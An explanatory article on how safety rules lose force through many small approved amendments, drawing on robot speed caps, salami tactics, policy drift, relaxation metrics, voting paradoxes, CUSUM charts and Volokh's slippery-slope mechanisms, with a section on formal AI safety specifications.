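# Cumulative weakening of safety rules through many small amendments

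## What cumulative weakening is

Cumulative weakening is the loss of a safety rule's force through a long series of small approved changes. The people who approve each change compare it with the current rule, find the difference slight, and accept it. After enough changes, the rule permits things that the people who first wrote it would have refused. Regulators of medical devices and banks have encountered the problem, constitutional courts have argued over it, and it now arises in the written safety policies of AI companies.

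Suppose a safety board caps a warehouse robot's speed at 1.0 metre per second, a slow walk. The operator asks for 4% more. The board considers the difference between 1.00 and 1.04 m/s and approves. The operator asks for another 4%, and the board approves 1.08. After 25 rounds the cap is about 2.67 m/s (1.04 multiplied by itself 25 times), which is a jog. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so a 300 kg robot that would have hit a person with 150 joules at the original cap now hits with about 1,070, roughly 7.1 times as much. Braking distance grows by the same factor if the brakes stay the same. The board approved each 4% rise without anyone asking it whether the robot should move at 2.67 m/s.

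Perhaps it should, since the first cap may have been a cautious guess and the robot may since have been given better sensors and a padded bumper. But the board doesn't know whether it should, because it spent 25 meetings on a different question.

### Stepwise checks, baseline checks and running totals

The speed cap is a *specification*, a statement of what a system may and may not do that is precise enough for a person, and sometimes a machine, to check. An *amendment* is an approved change to the text or formal content of a rule or specification. A *relaxation* is a change that permits something the rule previously forbade, or reduces what it requires. Many amendments, such as lowering the cap or fixing a typing error, relax nothing. A relaxation can also leave the stated limit unchanged. If the board redefines "speed" as the average over ten seconds, the written cap stays at 1.0 m/s, but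 the robot may now cover short stretches much faster.

The *baseline* is the version of the rule with which a reviewer compares a proposed amendment. The warehouse board made a *stepwise check*, comparing each amendment with the version immediately before it, so its baseline moved after every approval. At the 25th meeting it compared 2.67 with 2.56 and found a 4% increase, the same as at the first meeting.

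A *baseline check* compares the rule as it would stand after an amendment with the original version. At the 25th meeting, it compares 2.67 m/s with 1.00 m/s, an increase of 167%. The check does little unless somebody has also set a *cumulative limit*, a maximum for total relaxation. With a cumulative limit of 20%, the board would have approved four amendments, reaching 1.17 m/s, and refused the fifth, which would have raised the speed cap to 1.22 m/s. Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total if the number of steps is unlimited.

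The board could also keep a *running total*, the sum of all relaxations approved since the original version. The result depends on the unit. Adding up the increases in metres per second gives 1.67, the true increase. Adding up the percentages gives 25 times 4, or 100%, which would mean the cap had only doubled to 2.0 m/s. That figure is too low because each 4% increase applies to a higher cap than the one before.

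A running total and a baseline check can also give different results even when both are done properly. Suppose the board raises the cap to 1.04 m/s, lowers it back to 1.00 after a near miss, and later raises it to 1.04 again. The baseline check shows an increase of 0.04 m/s. The running total is 0.08 m/s because it includes both relaxations but not the tightening between them. For a single number like a speed, the baseline check is probably the better guide to present danger. The running total becomes more useful once someone has rewritten the rule in another form, such as a limit on impact force, because comparing it directly with the first version then takes guesswork.

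### Salami tactics

"Salami tactics", the common name for cutting a large change into small ones, comes from postwar Hungary. Matyas Rakosi led the country's Communist party, which won 17% of the vote in November 1945, against 56% for the Smallholders' Party, but controlled the state by 1948. In *How we took over Hungary*, Rakosi (1952) explained the method to a party training course. The Communists opened with modest claims, to keep opponents from "joining and mobilising forces against us", and then raised them. They asked for government control of the banks, and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. They asked for the mines, then for the big machine factories and foundries. Nationalising industry this way took four or five phases over several years.

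In the English text of the address, "Salami Tactics" refers only to the campaign that forced the Smallholders to expel their own politicians a few at a time. Time's *Hungary Salami Tactics* brought the phrase to English readers in 1952 and applied it to the escalating demands, "like cutting up a salami, thin slice after thin slice". People now use the phrase in this broader sense. At least one historian has suggested that it came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an opponent of Rakosi.

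The speech does not prove how well slicing works, because Rakosi was a victor describing his own foresight several years after the events. He also credited the Soviet army, and he said openly that the party took control of the state security service all at once rather than gradually, holding it from the day it was founded and refusing to discuss sharing it.

Scholars of international relations use the term for something close to Rakosi's practice. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) treats it as a strategy of repeated, limited *faits accomplis*. A state takes something small, and its rival must either accept the loss or fight over it. The strategy appeals to an expansionist state when, among other conditions, retaliation would be damaging, its gains are unlikely to be reversed, and it can calm fears that it will take more.

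All of this involves someone who knows the intended end result, but the warehouse example could happen without such a person. In one version, the operator wants 2.67 m/s from the start, expects a request for it to be refused, and instead files 25 requests, each small enough to be likely to pass. In another, 25 shift managers, each with a backlog and a sensible local reason, ask for a little more speed, and none has read the earlier files. Both versions produce the same sequence of speed caps and the same danger on the warehouse floor, so an investigator would need evidence from outside the rulebook, such as an internal plan or a pattern in the timing, to tell them apart.

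For the board, this is a reason to measure the total change first and consider motive afterwards. A baseline check stops both series at the same point, but the operators then respond differently. Shift managers will mostly complain about the limit. An operator with a plan will look for a relaxation that the board's measure fails to count, such as a new definition of "speed", so a defence against deliberate splitting must also prevent the applicant from choosing how the change is measured. Deliberate splitting can also be done in good faith. An engineer may want 2.67 m/s, tell the board so at the outset, and still raise the speed in small steps to check for problems at each one.

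### Other ways a rule loses force

Amendment is only one of the routes by which a rule can weaken, and in common usage people call nearly all of them "drift". The habit causes real confusion, because a remedy for one route can be useless against another. Here is the same speed cap weakening in five ways:

| Route | What changes | In the warehouse | Does comparing today's text with the original reveal it? |
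|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The approved text | The board raises the cap from 1.00 to 1.04 m/s | Yes |
| Layering | A new rule appears beside the old one | A separate "express aisle" policy allows 2 m/s in one aisle | Only if the comparison covers both documents |
| Conversion | The reading of the text | Managers start to read "speed" as the average over a shift | No |
| Policy drift | The world around the text | Loaded robots come to weigh twice as much, which doubles collision energy at 1.0 m/s | No |
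| Practical drift | What staff do | Technicians switch off the speed limiter to clear backlogs | No |

The political science term *policy drift*, as used in Hacker (2004), *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, refers to changes in a policy's operation or effect without significant changes in its structure. The main example is American health insurance. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, with a clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, but the states then became the main place where reformers tried to extend coverage. Companies rushed into self-financed plans to escape state rules and to share less risk with other firms. After that, employers only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause. Protection shrank even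 though the text did not change. Hacker allows that drift can be inadvertent but argues that much of it results from deliberate political efforts to prevent rules from being updated. A later article, *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, makes this part of the definition and treats the failure to update as the cause.

*Layering* and *conversion* come from the same literature. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* defines layering as the introduction of new rules on top of or alongside existing ones. Their example is a voucher scheme added to an otherwise unchanged school system. Over time, the scheme may undercut neighbourhood schools and their local funding. In conversion, the rule stays formally the same, but people exploit its ambiguities to apply it in a new way. Conversion can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. Mahoney and Thelen describe how officials,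 civil rights groups and courts turned the weak equal-employment provisions of the 1964 Civil Rights Act into a powerful affirmative action regime through interpretation.

Scholars disagree about whether amendments count as layering. Mahoney and Thelen include amendments and revisions, and they observe that small additions can accumulate into a big change over the long run, which is essentially cumulative weakening, though they don't use that term. Hacker limits layering to new policies that leave the old one in place and treats formal revision as a separate category. As the table shows, an exception in a second document relaxes a safety rule even when the document that contains the rule is unchanged.

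The two accounts also differ on when each route is likely. Hacker expects drift where officials have little discretion over a policy and the political system resists change. Mahoney and Thelen adapt that scheme but expect drift where opponents of change have strong vetoes and discretion is high. So the typology is more reliable for labelling routes than for predicting them. The accounts agree that when formal change is hard, people who want change look for other ways to get it, which is awkward for anyone who designs safeguards. If a warehouse board starts refusing amendments, for example, it will probably see more attempts to reinterpret "speed".

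*Practical drift* is the gap that opens between a written procedure and what people ordinarily do. Scott Snook coined the term in a study of a friendly-fire accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes the definition as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

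The case involved both a formal amendment and informal drift. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that a written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters had received an official exception because they made frequent trips to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots. That exception was an amendment to the rule. Practice also drifted from the written rules of engagement, because briefings had reduced them to a simplified form and some pilots were unaware of specific requirements. Real cases often combine amendment and drift, and an investigator who attributes everything to drift will miss the changes that someone officially approved.

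Aviation has since adopted the idea. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) contrasts a system's baseline performance, as designed, with its performance in daily operation, and repeats Snook's view that some departure from the baseline is inevitable, however careful the design. Equipment does not always work as expected, some procedures cannot be followed in certain conditions, and staff find workarounds that keep the operation going but may bypass a safety control.

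Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give the example of aircraft that taxi themselves. To free up a runway in clear, dry weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline than the approved safety case allows, or let a doubtful vision system stay engaged for longer. Nothing bad happens, so nobody sees a violation, and the operators loosen something else. Denney and Pai stress that the operators are trading safety for performance, not trying to subvert the rules. They propose holding the operation to an approved level of *risk*, such as no more than one sideways runway departure per million taxi operations, and continuing to measure against it. This baseline can reveal weakening that comparing versions of the rules would miss, though detecting a change in the risk of very rare accidents takes a great deal of operating data.

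### Why formal AI safety specifications face the problem

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A proof would rule out failures that testers can miss. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, preferably settled by collective deliberation.

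Such a proof shows that a system meets the specification in force at the time, but not how far that specification has changed. A verifier using the original robot cap can certify that the robot stays below 1.0 m/s. After 25 amendments, the same verifier can certify that it stays below 2.67 m/s, and both certificates are correct. If a public deliberation set the first limit and engineers reached the second through amendments, the later certificate still appears to reflect the public's decision.

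Relaxing a specification is also harder to notice than tightening it. When engineers tighten a specification, some systems that used to pass will fail, and somebody has to deal with the failures. When they relax it, every system that satisfied the old version still satisfies the new one. A specification in the proof assistant Isabelle could therefore weaken edit by edit while its proofs kept passing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as "harm" are vague and hard to formalise, especially for systems that work in open-ended settings, so a first specification for such a system will almost certainly need correcting.

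## What the mathematics of small steps shows

Most specifications will need correcting at some point, so limiting the total change requires a way to measure it. One way is to treat a rule as the set of behaviours it permits. For a metal press in a factory, each way a press cycle can go is a behaviour, and the safety rule permits some of these and forbids the rest. Each behaviour is given a weight of zero or more, with bigger weights for the ones that matter more. If an amendment changes the permitted set from A to B, the relaxation r(A, B) is the total weight of the behaviours in B but not in A. Tightening adds nothing to it. When B permits nothing that A forbade, B is a *refinement* of A and r(A, B) is zero.

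### Adding up the steps

This measure obeys the triangle inequality. For any three rules,

r(A, C) ≤ r(A, B) + r(B, C).

To prove it, pick any behaviour that C permits and A forbids. Its weight is part of r(A, B) if B permits it and part of r(B, C) if B forbids it, so the right-hand side always includes it.

The inequality implies that the total relaxation over n amendments is at most the sum of the steps. A stepwise check that caps each step at e therefore guarantees only that the total stays within n × e. The total reaches that limit if every amendment permits something new of size e and no amendment withdraws an earlier permission. With a cap of 1 unit, 40 amendments can therefore add 40 units. A baseline check caps r(original, current) directly, so its limit does not depend on the number of amendments.

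Computer scientists have built several distances of this kind. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) covers a notation for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the ram never moves while the guard is open". It defines the distance between two statements as the weight of everything that satisfies one but not the other, and proves the triangle inequality for it. That distance is less useful for safety because it is two-sided, counting a tightening as much as a loosening. *Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) replaces the yes-or-no question of refinement with a distance, and draws on earlier work on directed distances, whose value can depend on which specification comes first. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (2018) offers one measure of how much two specifications overlap and another of how much one must grow to include the other. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic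 Processes* (2026) builds on this work.

The size of an edit to the text can be a poor guide to any of these distances. Suppose an amendment lets every step of a machine's cycle run one millisecond late. If only the worst single delay matters, the permitted behaviour has loosened by one millisecond. If delays add up, with each later one discounted by a further factor of λ, *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) gives a bound of 1/(1 − λ) milliseconds, which is ten when λ is 0.9. If the distance is how far one machine can get ahead of another, some small edits allow an unbounded gap, because the delays accumulate for as long as the machines run.

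### Reversals and trade-offs

A limit on the running total of relaxations can block harmless amendments, because the total includes relaxations that the board has since reversed. Suppose the board loosens the press rule by 2 units every summer, when orders peak, and tightens it by 2 units every autumn. A limit of 10 on the running total would block the sixth summer's amendment, even though the rule would be no looser than it was in the first summer.

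A running total can also discourage caution. Suppose the board tightens the rule by 5 units after an accident and later restores the original text. Restoring it adds 5 to the total, even though the press is allowed to do only what the original rule allowed. A board that foresees this may decide not to tighten the rule.

Subtracting tightenings from loosenings can hide a new hazard when the two concern different behaviours. Suppose the board bans running the press during cleaning, which removes 5 units of permitted behaviour, and then allows running it with the guard ajar, which adds 5. The net change is zero, but the operator now faces a hazard that the original rule excluded. The value of r(original, current) is 5, because newly banned behaviour does not offset newly permitted behaviour.

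A running total avoids both problems if it counts only behaviours that the original rule forbade, adding each one when the board permits it and subtracting it when the board withdraws permission. This total equals the baseline check after every amendment. Some trades between hazards are still worth making, but the measure does not identify which ones. Separate limits for each hazard would at least force somebody to argue for a trade openly.

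A series of small trade-offs can leave a system worse on every measure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic program. The simulated regulator approves an update if it improves either sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) and doesn't worsen the other by more than 5 percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Two successive updates leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

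Feng and colleagues ran this 50 times, for 200 rounds each time. The program started with a specificity of 78.7% and a sensitivity of 78.8%. Under a policy that compared each version with the last approved one, specificity fell to 71.9% and sensitivity to 71.5%. Under a policy that compared each version with the original, specificity fell to 77.8% and sensitivity to 77.9%.

The results so far favour the baseline check, but in another simulation the stepwise policy did better. The manufacturer's proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The starting program was weak, at 69.7% on both measures, so almost anything beat it. Because a fixed baseline protects only the original level of performance, the baseline policy let the program slide back from its best. It approved 43 versions on average and ended at 74.9%, while the stepwise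 policy approved about four and ended at 80.1%.

Feng and colleagues also tested a policy that compares each candidate with every version approved so far, and it did well in both simulations. Some readers may reasonably be wary of copying this policy directly into a rulebook. Higher accuracy is always welcome, but an earlier tightening of a safety rule may have been a mistake, and a board that had to match the rule's strictest past version could never undo it.

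### Why the weight must reflect severity

Suppose one amendment to the press rule permits 500 new behaviours, each of which scuffs a workpiece, and another permits one new behaviour, in which the ram closes on a hand. Counting behaviours makes the first amendment 500 times as large. Weighting each behaviour by how often it would happen and how bad it would be can make the second larger. If each kind of scuff happens once a year and has a severity of 1, the first amendment weighs 500. If the hand injury happens once in 100 years and has a severity of 100,000, the second weighs 1,000. The triangle inequality still holds with these weights, because its proof needs only weights that add up and are never negative.

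Some dangerous relaxations add almost no behaviours. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes an edit that changed "<" to "≤" at the capacity of a tank. Under the old rule, a full tank was unsafe because it leaves no room for a disturbance or a measurement error. The edit permits one extra water level. A single point on a continuous scale has zero length, so a measure of relaxation based on length would be zero.

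Severity weights already appear in flight control. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) defines a normal region of operation inside a larger region that the aircraft must never leave. Time spent outside the normal region adds to a running total, which grows faster in more damaging states and must stay within a fixed limit. The outer boundary is useful because it applies even when the total is far below that limit. A board could likewise set absolute limits on a few behaviours that it would never want to trade off against others.

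The board also has to settle the severities before the series begins, for the same reason that it shouldn't let an applicant redefine "speed".

### Two interlocks

Even with good weights, a reviewer gets the wrong total by adding up the wrong comparisons. Suppose the press has two independent interlocks, a guard switch and a light beam, and either one can stop the ram when a hand is in the way. Each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, so both fail together once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). One department asks to remove the switch, and another asks to remove the beam.

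| Interlocks required | Failures per million demands | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Beam only | 1,000 | 999 |
| Switch only | 1,000 | 999 |
| Neither | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

A reviewer who compares each request with the original and adds the results gets an increase of 1,998 per million, or about 2 in 1,000. With both interlocks gone, the press fails on every demand, which is about 500 times that estimate.

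This doesn't contradict the triangle inequality, which requires the second step to start from where the first one ended. Measured that way, the steps add up to the correct total, 999 + 999,000 = 999,999. The reviewer added two steps that both started from the original rule. One amendment permits running with the beam alone and the other with the switch alone, but only the two together permit running with neither.

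A stepwise check would have caught this, because it would have shown the second removal raising failures from 1,000 per million to a million. Organisations risk this error when they process requests in parallel and each reviewer looks at the same published text. A baseline check has to assess the combined rule, including every amendment already approved and any others awaiting a decision. The check also depends on the original figures being right. If the switch and the beam share a power supply, their failures are not independent, and the press's failure rate was always higher than one in a million.

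### Majorities that leave everyone worse off

Suppose instead that three departments vote on each amendment, and that each department supports whatever benefits it.

| | Production | Maintenance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Amendment 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Amendment 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every amendment passes by 2 votes to 1, yet all three departments end up worse off than when they started. As a package, the three amendments would have lost 3 to 0. The series would have ended early if the departments had voted at each stage between the amended text and the original. After two amendments their totals are +2, −2 and −2, so the original would have won 2 to 1.

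Amendments with this pattern can come from vote trading. Suppose each department wants exemptions that give it 2.5 and take 1.5 from each of the others. Any one exemption would fail by 2 votes to 1. But if production and maintenance each support one of the other's exemptions, both pass, the two traders gain 1 each, and quality loses 3. If every pair of departments makes one such deal, the totals are those in the table. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, proved that even though each trade benefits the traders, it may harm the others, and everybody can end up worse off when everybody trades. They thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial and that systematic trading caused the trouble.

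The departments' votes also form a cycle, since each new text beat the one before it and the original beats the last one. Koehler proved in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that vote trading requires the same preferences that produce such majority cycles.

How far can somebody push a committee by exploiting cycles? In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that a person who controls the agenda can almost always lead a majority from any policy to any other by a series of votes. The conditions are demanding, as Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out:

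- Policies vary in at least two dimensions, and each voter prefers whichever of two policies lies closer to that voter's ideal.
- Every policy loses to some other policy, which is almost always the case in two or more dimensions.
- The person setting the agenda knows everyone's preferences.
- Voters choose sincerely between the current policy and the new one, even when they barely prefer one to the other.
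- The agenda can be as long as necessary, and each proposal can differ from the last by any amount.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. An agenda can then lead even to policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative, as in the table.

The theorem doesn't cover a vote on a single number, such as the warehouse robot's speed cap, because such a vote has only one dimension. Rules with several provisions are more exposed, but even there the theorem describes something rather different from slow drift. Feld and colleagues measure distance from the centre of opinion in units of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. One vote can move policy outward by at most two yolk radii, so moving it ten radii takes at least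 five votes. Moving it at close to that speed requires proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

A limit on the size of each proposal therefore does more than the n × e bound suggests. With a limit of six radii per step, an agenda setter who starts two radii out can still move two radii further out in one vote, but can add at most 0.58 radii when starting from ten and 0.2 when starting from 30. The best protection is the old parliamentary custom of entering the existing policy last in the voting, which acts as a baseline check. Whatever proposal survives the earlier votes must beat the existing policy, so the final result can be at most two radii further out than the starting point.

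Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters. A safety board with three members may not have that protection.

### Splitting a request to stay under a threshold

Even without a voting paradox, an applicant has reason to split a large change into small ones if small changes get an easier review and everybody knows the threshold. Suppose a relaxation of up to 5 units needs only a quick sign-off, while anything larger needs a full review that takes 60 days. An operator wants 40 units, and each filing takes 3 days of paperwork. A single request would take 63 days and eight requests of 5 units would take 24, so the operator will probably split the request.

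Raising the fixed cost per amendment can change that. At 10 days of paperwork each, the eight requests cost 80 days and the single request costs 70. In general, if splitting takes n requests, each filing costs F and a full review costs R, splitting saves effort when

(n − 1) × F < R.

The formula also shows why this is a weak defence. An operator who wants 10 units needs only two requests, so F would have to exceed the effort of the full review itself, and nobody would run a process in which fixing a typing error takes more than 60 days. Splitting is also more attractive when the full review may end in refusal. If the operator values the change at V days of effort and expects refusal with probability p, splitting is worthwhile when (n − 1) × F < R + pV. With V at 200 and p at one half, the F needed to deter an eight-way split rises from about 9 days to about 23.

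Applying the threshold to the cumulative relaxation works better. The operator's second request would bring the total to 10 units and trigger the full review, so splitting the change would let at most the first 5 units avoid it. The drawback is that when several applicants share one limit, whoever files first uses up the approvals available without full review.

Rewarding manufacturers for the number of approved changes can also cause problems. Some of the approval policies that Feng and colleagues designed allow more errors to a manufacturer with a good record. A manufacturer could inflate a count of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable as a replacement for the other, so they counted only versions that had shown a real improvement.

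### Alarms for a steady run of small changes

Factories have long had a similar problem with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, watches for a shift that is too small to notice in any one measurement. Each new deviation x goes into a running sum after the subtraction of a fixed allowance k, and the sum never drops below zero:

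new sum = max(0, old sum + x − k).

The chart sounds an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Suppose every amendment relaxes a rule by 0.5, the allowance is 0.25 and the alarm sounds above 2. The sum grows by 0.25 each time. After eight amendments it is 2, and the ninth raises it to 2.25 and sets off the alarm. An alarm based on each amendment alone, with a threshold of 1, would never go off.

Because the sum cannot go below zero, a long quiet period does not offset later relaxations. But the chart subtracts an allowance of 0.25 from each change, so it would stay at zero through a thousand relaxations of 0.2 each, which add up to 200. Page designed it for noisy measurements, where some allowance is necessary to avoid constant false alarms. A lower threshold catches real shifts sooner but causes more false alarms. An approved amendment has a known size and no noise, so a board has little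 reason to ignore the first 0.25 of each one. The chart seems better suited to practical drift, where an inspector has to infer the change from accident reports or operating data.

*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) applies a related idea to changing software by measuring accumulated displacement and movement relative to the declared constraints currently in force. Amending those constraints would also change the point of comparison, so this kind of monitoring also needs a baseline check.

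### Budgets for risk and privacy

Risk can build up across versions of a system even if no version is more dangerous than the last. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, consider robots that repeatedly update themselves. If δ₁ bounds the probability of a safety violation during the first round, δ₂ during the second, and so on, then

P(at least one violation in n rounds) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.

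The chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances in each round, a limit mathematicians call the union bound. With 100 rounds at 1 in 1,000 each, that limit is 10%. If the rounds were independent, the actual chance would be about 9.5%, so the bound is close here, and it holds even if they aren't independent. After 1,000 rounds the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful to the operator.

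The bound is only as reliable as the figures it uses. Zhou and colleagues stress that each δ must remain valid as the system adapts, so an estimate based on an obsolete model of the robot is not enough. Trials of rejected updates also count, because a robot can hurt somebody while engineers test a version they never adopt.

An operator can keep the total below 1% forever by allowing 0.5% in the first round, 0.25% in the second, and half the previous allowance in each later round. By the tenth round, though, the allowance is about 1 in 100,000, and proving that a robot meets it may take more testing than is practical. Feng and colleagues had the same problem with their limit on mistaken approvals. They solved it by counting only a moving window of the latest 15 rounds, which lets the regulator keep approving updates. The guarantee therefore covers each window, not the whole life of the product.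 They suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years.

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual, tracks total privacy loss by adding up the loss from each release. A calculation is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ can change the probability of the combined result by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which equals e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the parameters add. One release at ε = 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.11, and ten allow about 2.72. A data holder can set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, subtract each release's ε from it, and stop publishing when it runs out. The US Census Bureau published results from the 2020 census under such a budget.

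Simply adding the privacy loss from each release can overstate the total. For 100 releases at 0.1 each, the sum is 10, while a sharper theorem gives about 6.3 if the guarantee allows a one-in-a-million slack. A privacy budget still has to be a running total, because released answers can't be taken back. A board, by contrast, can restore an old rule, which reduces the weakening measured by a baseline check.

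## Why reviewers accept small changes: mechanisms and experiments

The warehouse board could have looked up its original speed cap at any of its 25 meetings and compared it with the proposed one in a few seconds. Lawyers, economists and psychologists have offered several explanations for why competent people would fail to do this, or do it and approve the change anyway. Their arguments are mostly good, but the experiments behind them are weaker than their reputation suggests.

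In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later adopt B, which you oppose. A board member who approves 1.04 m/s may see a clear difference between that and 2.67 m/s, but later members who draw the line elsewhere could still approve 2.67 m/s. Volokh's examples come from American law and mostly concern growing restrictions on guns, drugs or privacy, but the same mechanisms can loosen a safety rule.

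### Too small to argue about

Volokh calls the mechanism closest to the warehouse example "small change tolerance". If a legislator proposes to ban .50-calibre rifles, for example, most people won't care. Hardly anybody owns one, and nobody claims that the ban would do much to crime or gun rights. Volokh thinks this indifference is reasonable, because people have limited time and would rather spend it on big questions. If they have to take a view, they tend to defer to institutions they generally trust, since working out their own answer would take more effort than the decision seems to deserve.

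News coverage makes this worse because journalists prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one. A series of amendments may therefore get the least attention when the total change is largest.

Reviewers also accept small changes because fighting them looks petty or extreme. Legislators who have to keep working together would rather save their disputes for larger matters such as the budget. People who dislike the current rule often don't mind seeming insistent, so they keep pushing and meet little resistance. Small points are also the easiest to concede in a bargain.

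Courts have a similar problem. Judges on a panel may let a colleague's draft pass because they can't debate every detail of every case, and a decision close to earlier ones gets less scrutiny than an outlier. Volokh adds that a judge who slightly broadens a rule often says it was always that broad. A reviewer who relies on such descriptions will unknowingly compare later changes with the broadened rule instead of the original.

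These mechanisms can tighten safety rules as well as relax them, because deference favours whatever the trusted institutions want and apathy favours whichever side cares more. But the people a safety rule restricts will often notice it more than the people it protects. In the warehouse, the operator feels the speed cap every working day, while the people a robot might hit probably don't know that the board is meeting.

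### When one approval prepares the next

An approval can also change what people think is right, which Volokh calls an attitude-altering slope. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress debated similar tracking of email addresses and web pages. Most people on both sides accepted the telephone decision as correct and argued over whether the new powers resembled the old one. Few asked whether the old power had been a good idea, although the Court had decided only that it was constitutional.

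Volokh thinks this can be sensible. For example, a person who knows little about a drug may take its illegality as a sign that experts found it dangerous. He expects the effect to be strongest where people lack firm views, the subject looks complicated and the public trusts the institution that made the earlier decision. He calls these conjectures unproven. If they are right, technical safety rules are unusually exposed to the effect, since most of them meet all three conditions.

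People may also remember a permission better than its limits. American copyright, trademark and publicity laws each restrict speech narrowly and have their own exceptions. Volokh argues that some courts and commentators have merged them into the much broader idea that legislatures may create any intellectual property right they like. Likewise, if a warehouse board allows 2 m/s in one aisle, at night, with trained staff, people may later remember only that it allowed 2 m/s.

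The range of options also affects which one people choose. In an experiment that Volokh describes, people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, and 50% took the mid-range model. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, 72% did. Similarly, after an amendment, the original rule can drop out of the discussion while a more radical proposal appears at the other end, so an option that used to look extreme becomes the compromise.

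A cost-lowering slope needs no change of attitude at all. Volokh's example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps:

- 20% of voters oppose any cameras.
- 20% want cameras, but only if the police soon erase the tapes and don't use face recognition.
- 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent storage.

However, 30% of the people who like cameras think they cost too much, so a proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote and fail. The modest system gets 56% and passes. A few years later the city already owns the cameras, so nobody objects to the cost, and the full system gets 60%. The voters who wanted only the modest system have helped bring in the one they most dislike, though nobody changed their mind, as with the three departments' votes in the previous section.

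The same thing could happen in the warehouse. An operator who buys motors and brakes rated for 2 m/s to use a 1.2 m/s cap can later ask for 2 m/s at almost no extra cost. Experience can also make increases easier, because staff who have learned to run robots safely at one speed will find the next less daunting.

Finally, a decision can change who has political power. Suppose half the public own guns, and 20% of owners and 75% of non-owners support a total ban on handguns. That gives the ban 47.5% support. The legislature then requires expensive training for new buyers, which existing owners accept because it doesn't affect them. If ownership falls to 40%, support for the ban rises to 53%, even though opinion within each group hasn't changed. Relaxing a rule can similarly create supporters of the change. Once customers have signed contracts that assume faster robots, anyone who proposes to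 restore the old speed cap will face organised opposition.

### Volokh's cautions

Volokh claims only that A can make B more likely, not that it must. People accept police departments even though a police department is, in some sense, a first step towards a police state. He also concedes that slippage is unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and don't have the sort of preferences that make a compromise unstable. In that case, a majority that wants to stop at A can do so. He thinks the argument "oppose this, it's a slippery slope" deserves its bad reputation because people who make it rarely explain how the slipping would happen.

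Volokh admits that evidence is the article's weak point. He chose hypothetical examples over case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one decision caused a later one or whether the later one would have happened anyway. So he shows that the mechanisms are plausible, but can't say how often they operate.

A change of attitude may also be good. Someone who opposes a broad market in human organs might reconsider after seeing a limited one work well. Volokh suggests that an opponent of a larger change, B, can still support a smaller one, A, if they doubt their own judgement about B and if whatever would persuade others would probably persuade them too. A year of operation at 1.2 m/s gives a safety board real evidence about the safety of that speed.

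But people can misread such evidence. Volokh notes that benefits often appear sooner than costs, and that the people who backed a change may be the ones who evaluate it. The warehouse will see faster deliveries within a day, while a rare collision may take years to appear. NASA's managers were similarly reassured when shuttles came back safely with damaged seals. Volokh advises doubters to insist on a sound method of evaluation while A is still under debate, because they have the most bargaining power then.

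### Pills that change the judge

Approving a change can alter the reviewer's own values. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses an offer of $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He then accepts $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be one of the most peaceful people alive and could give the money to charity.

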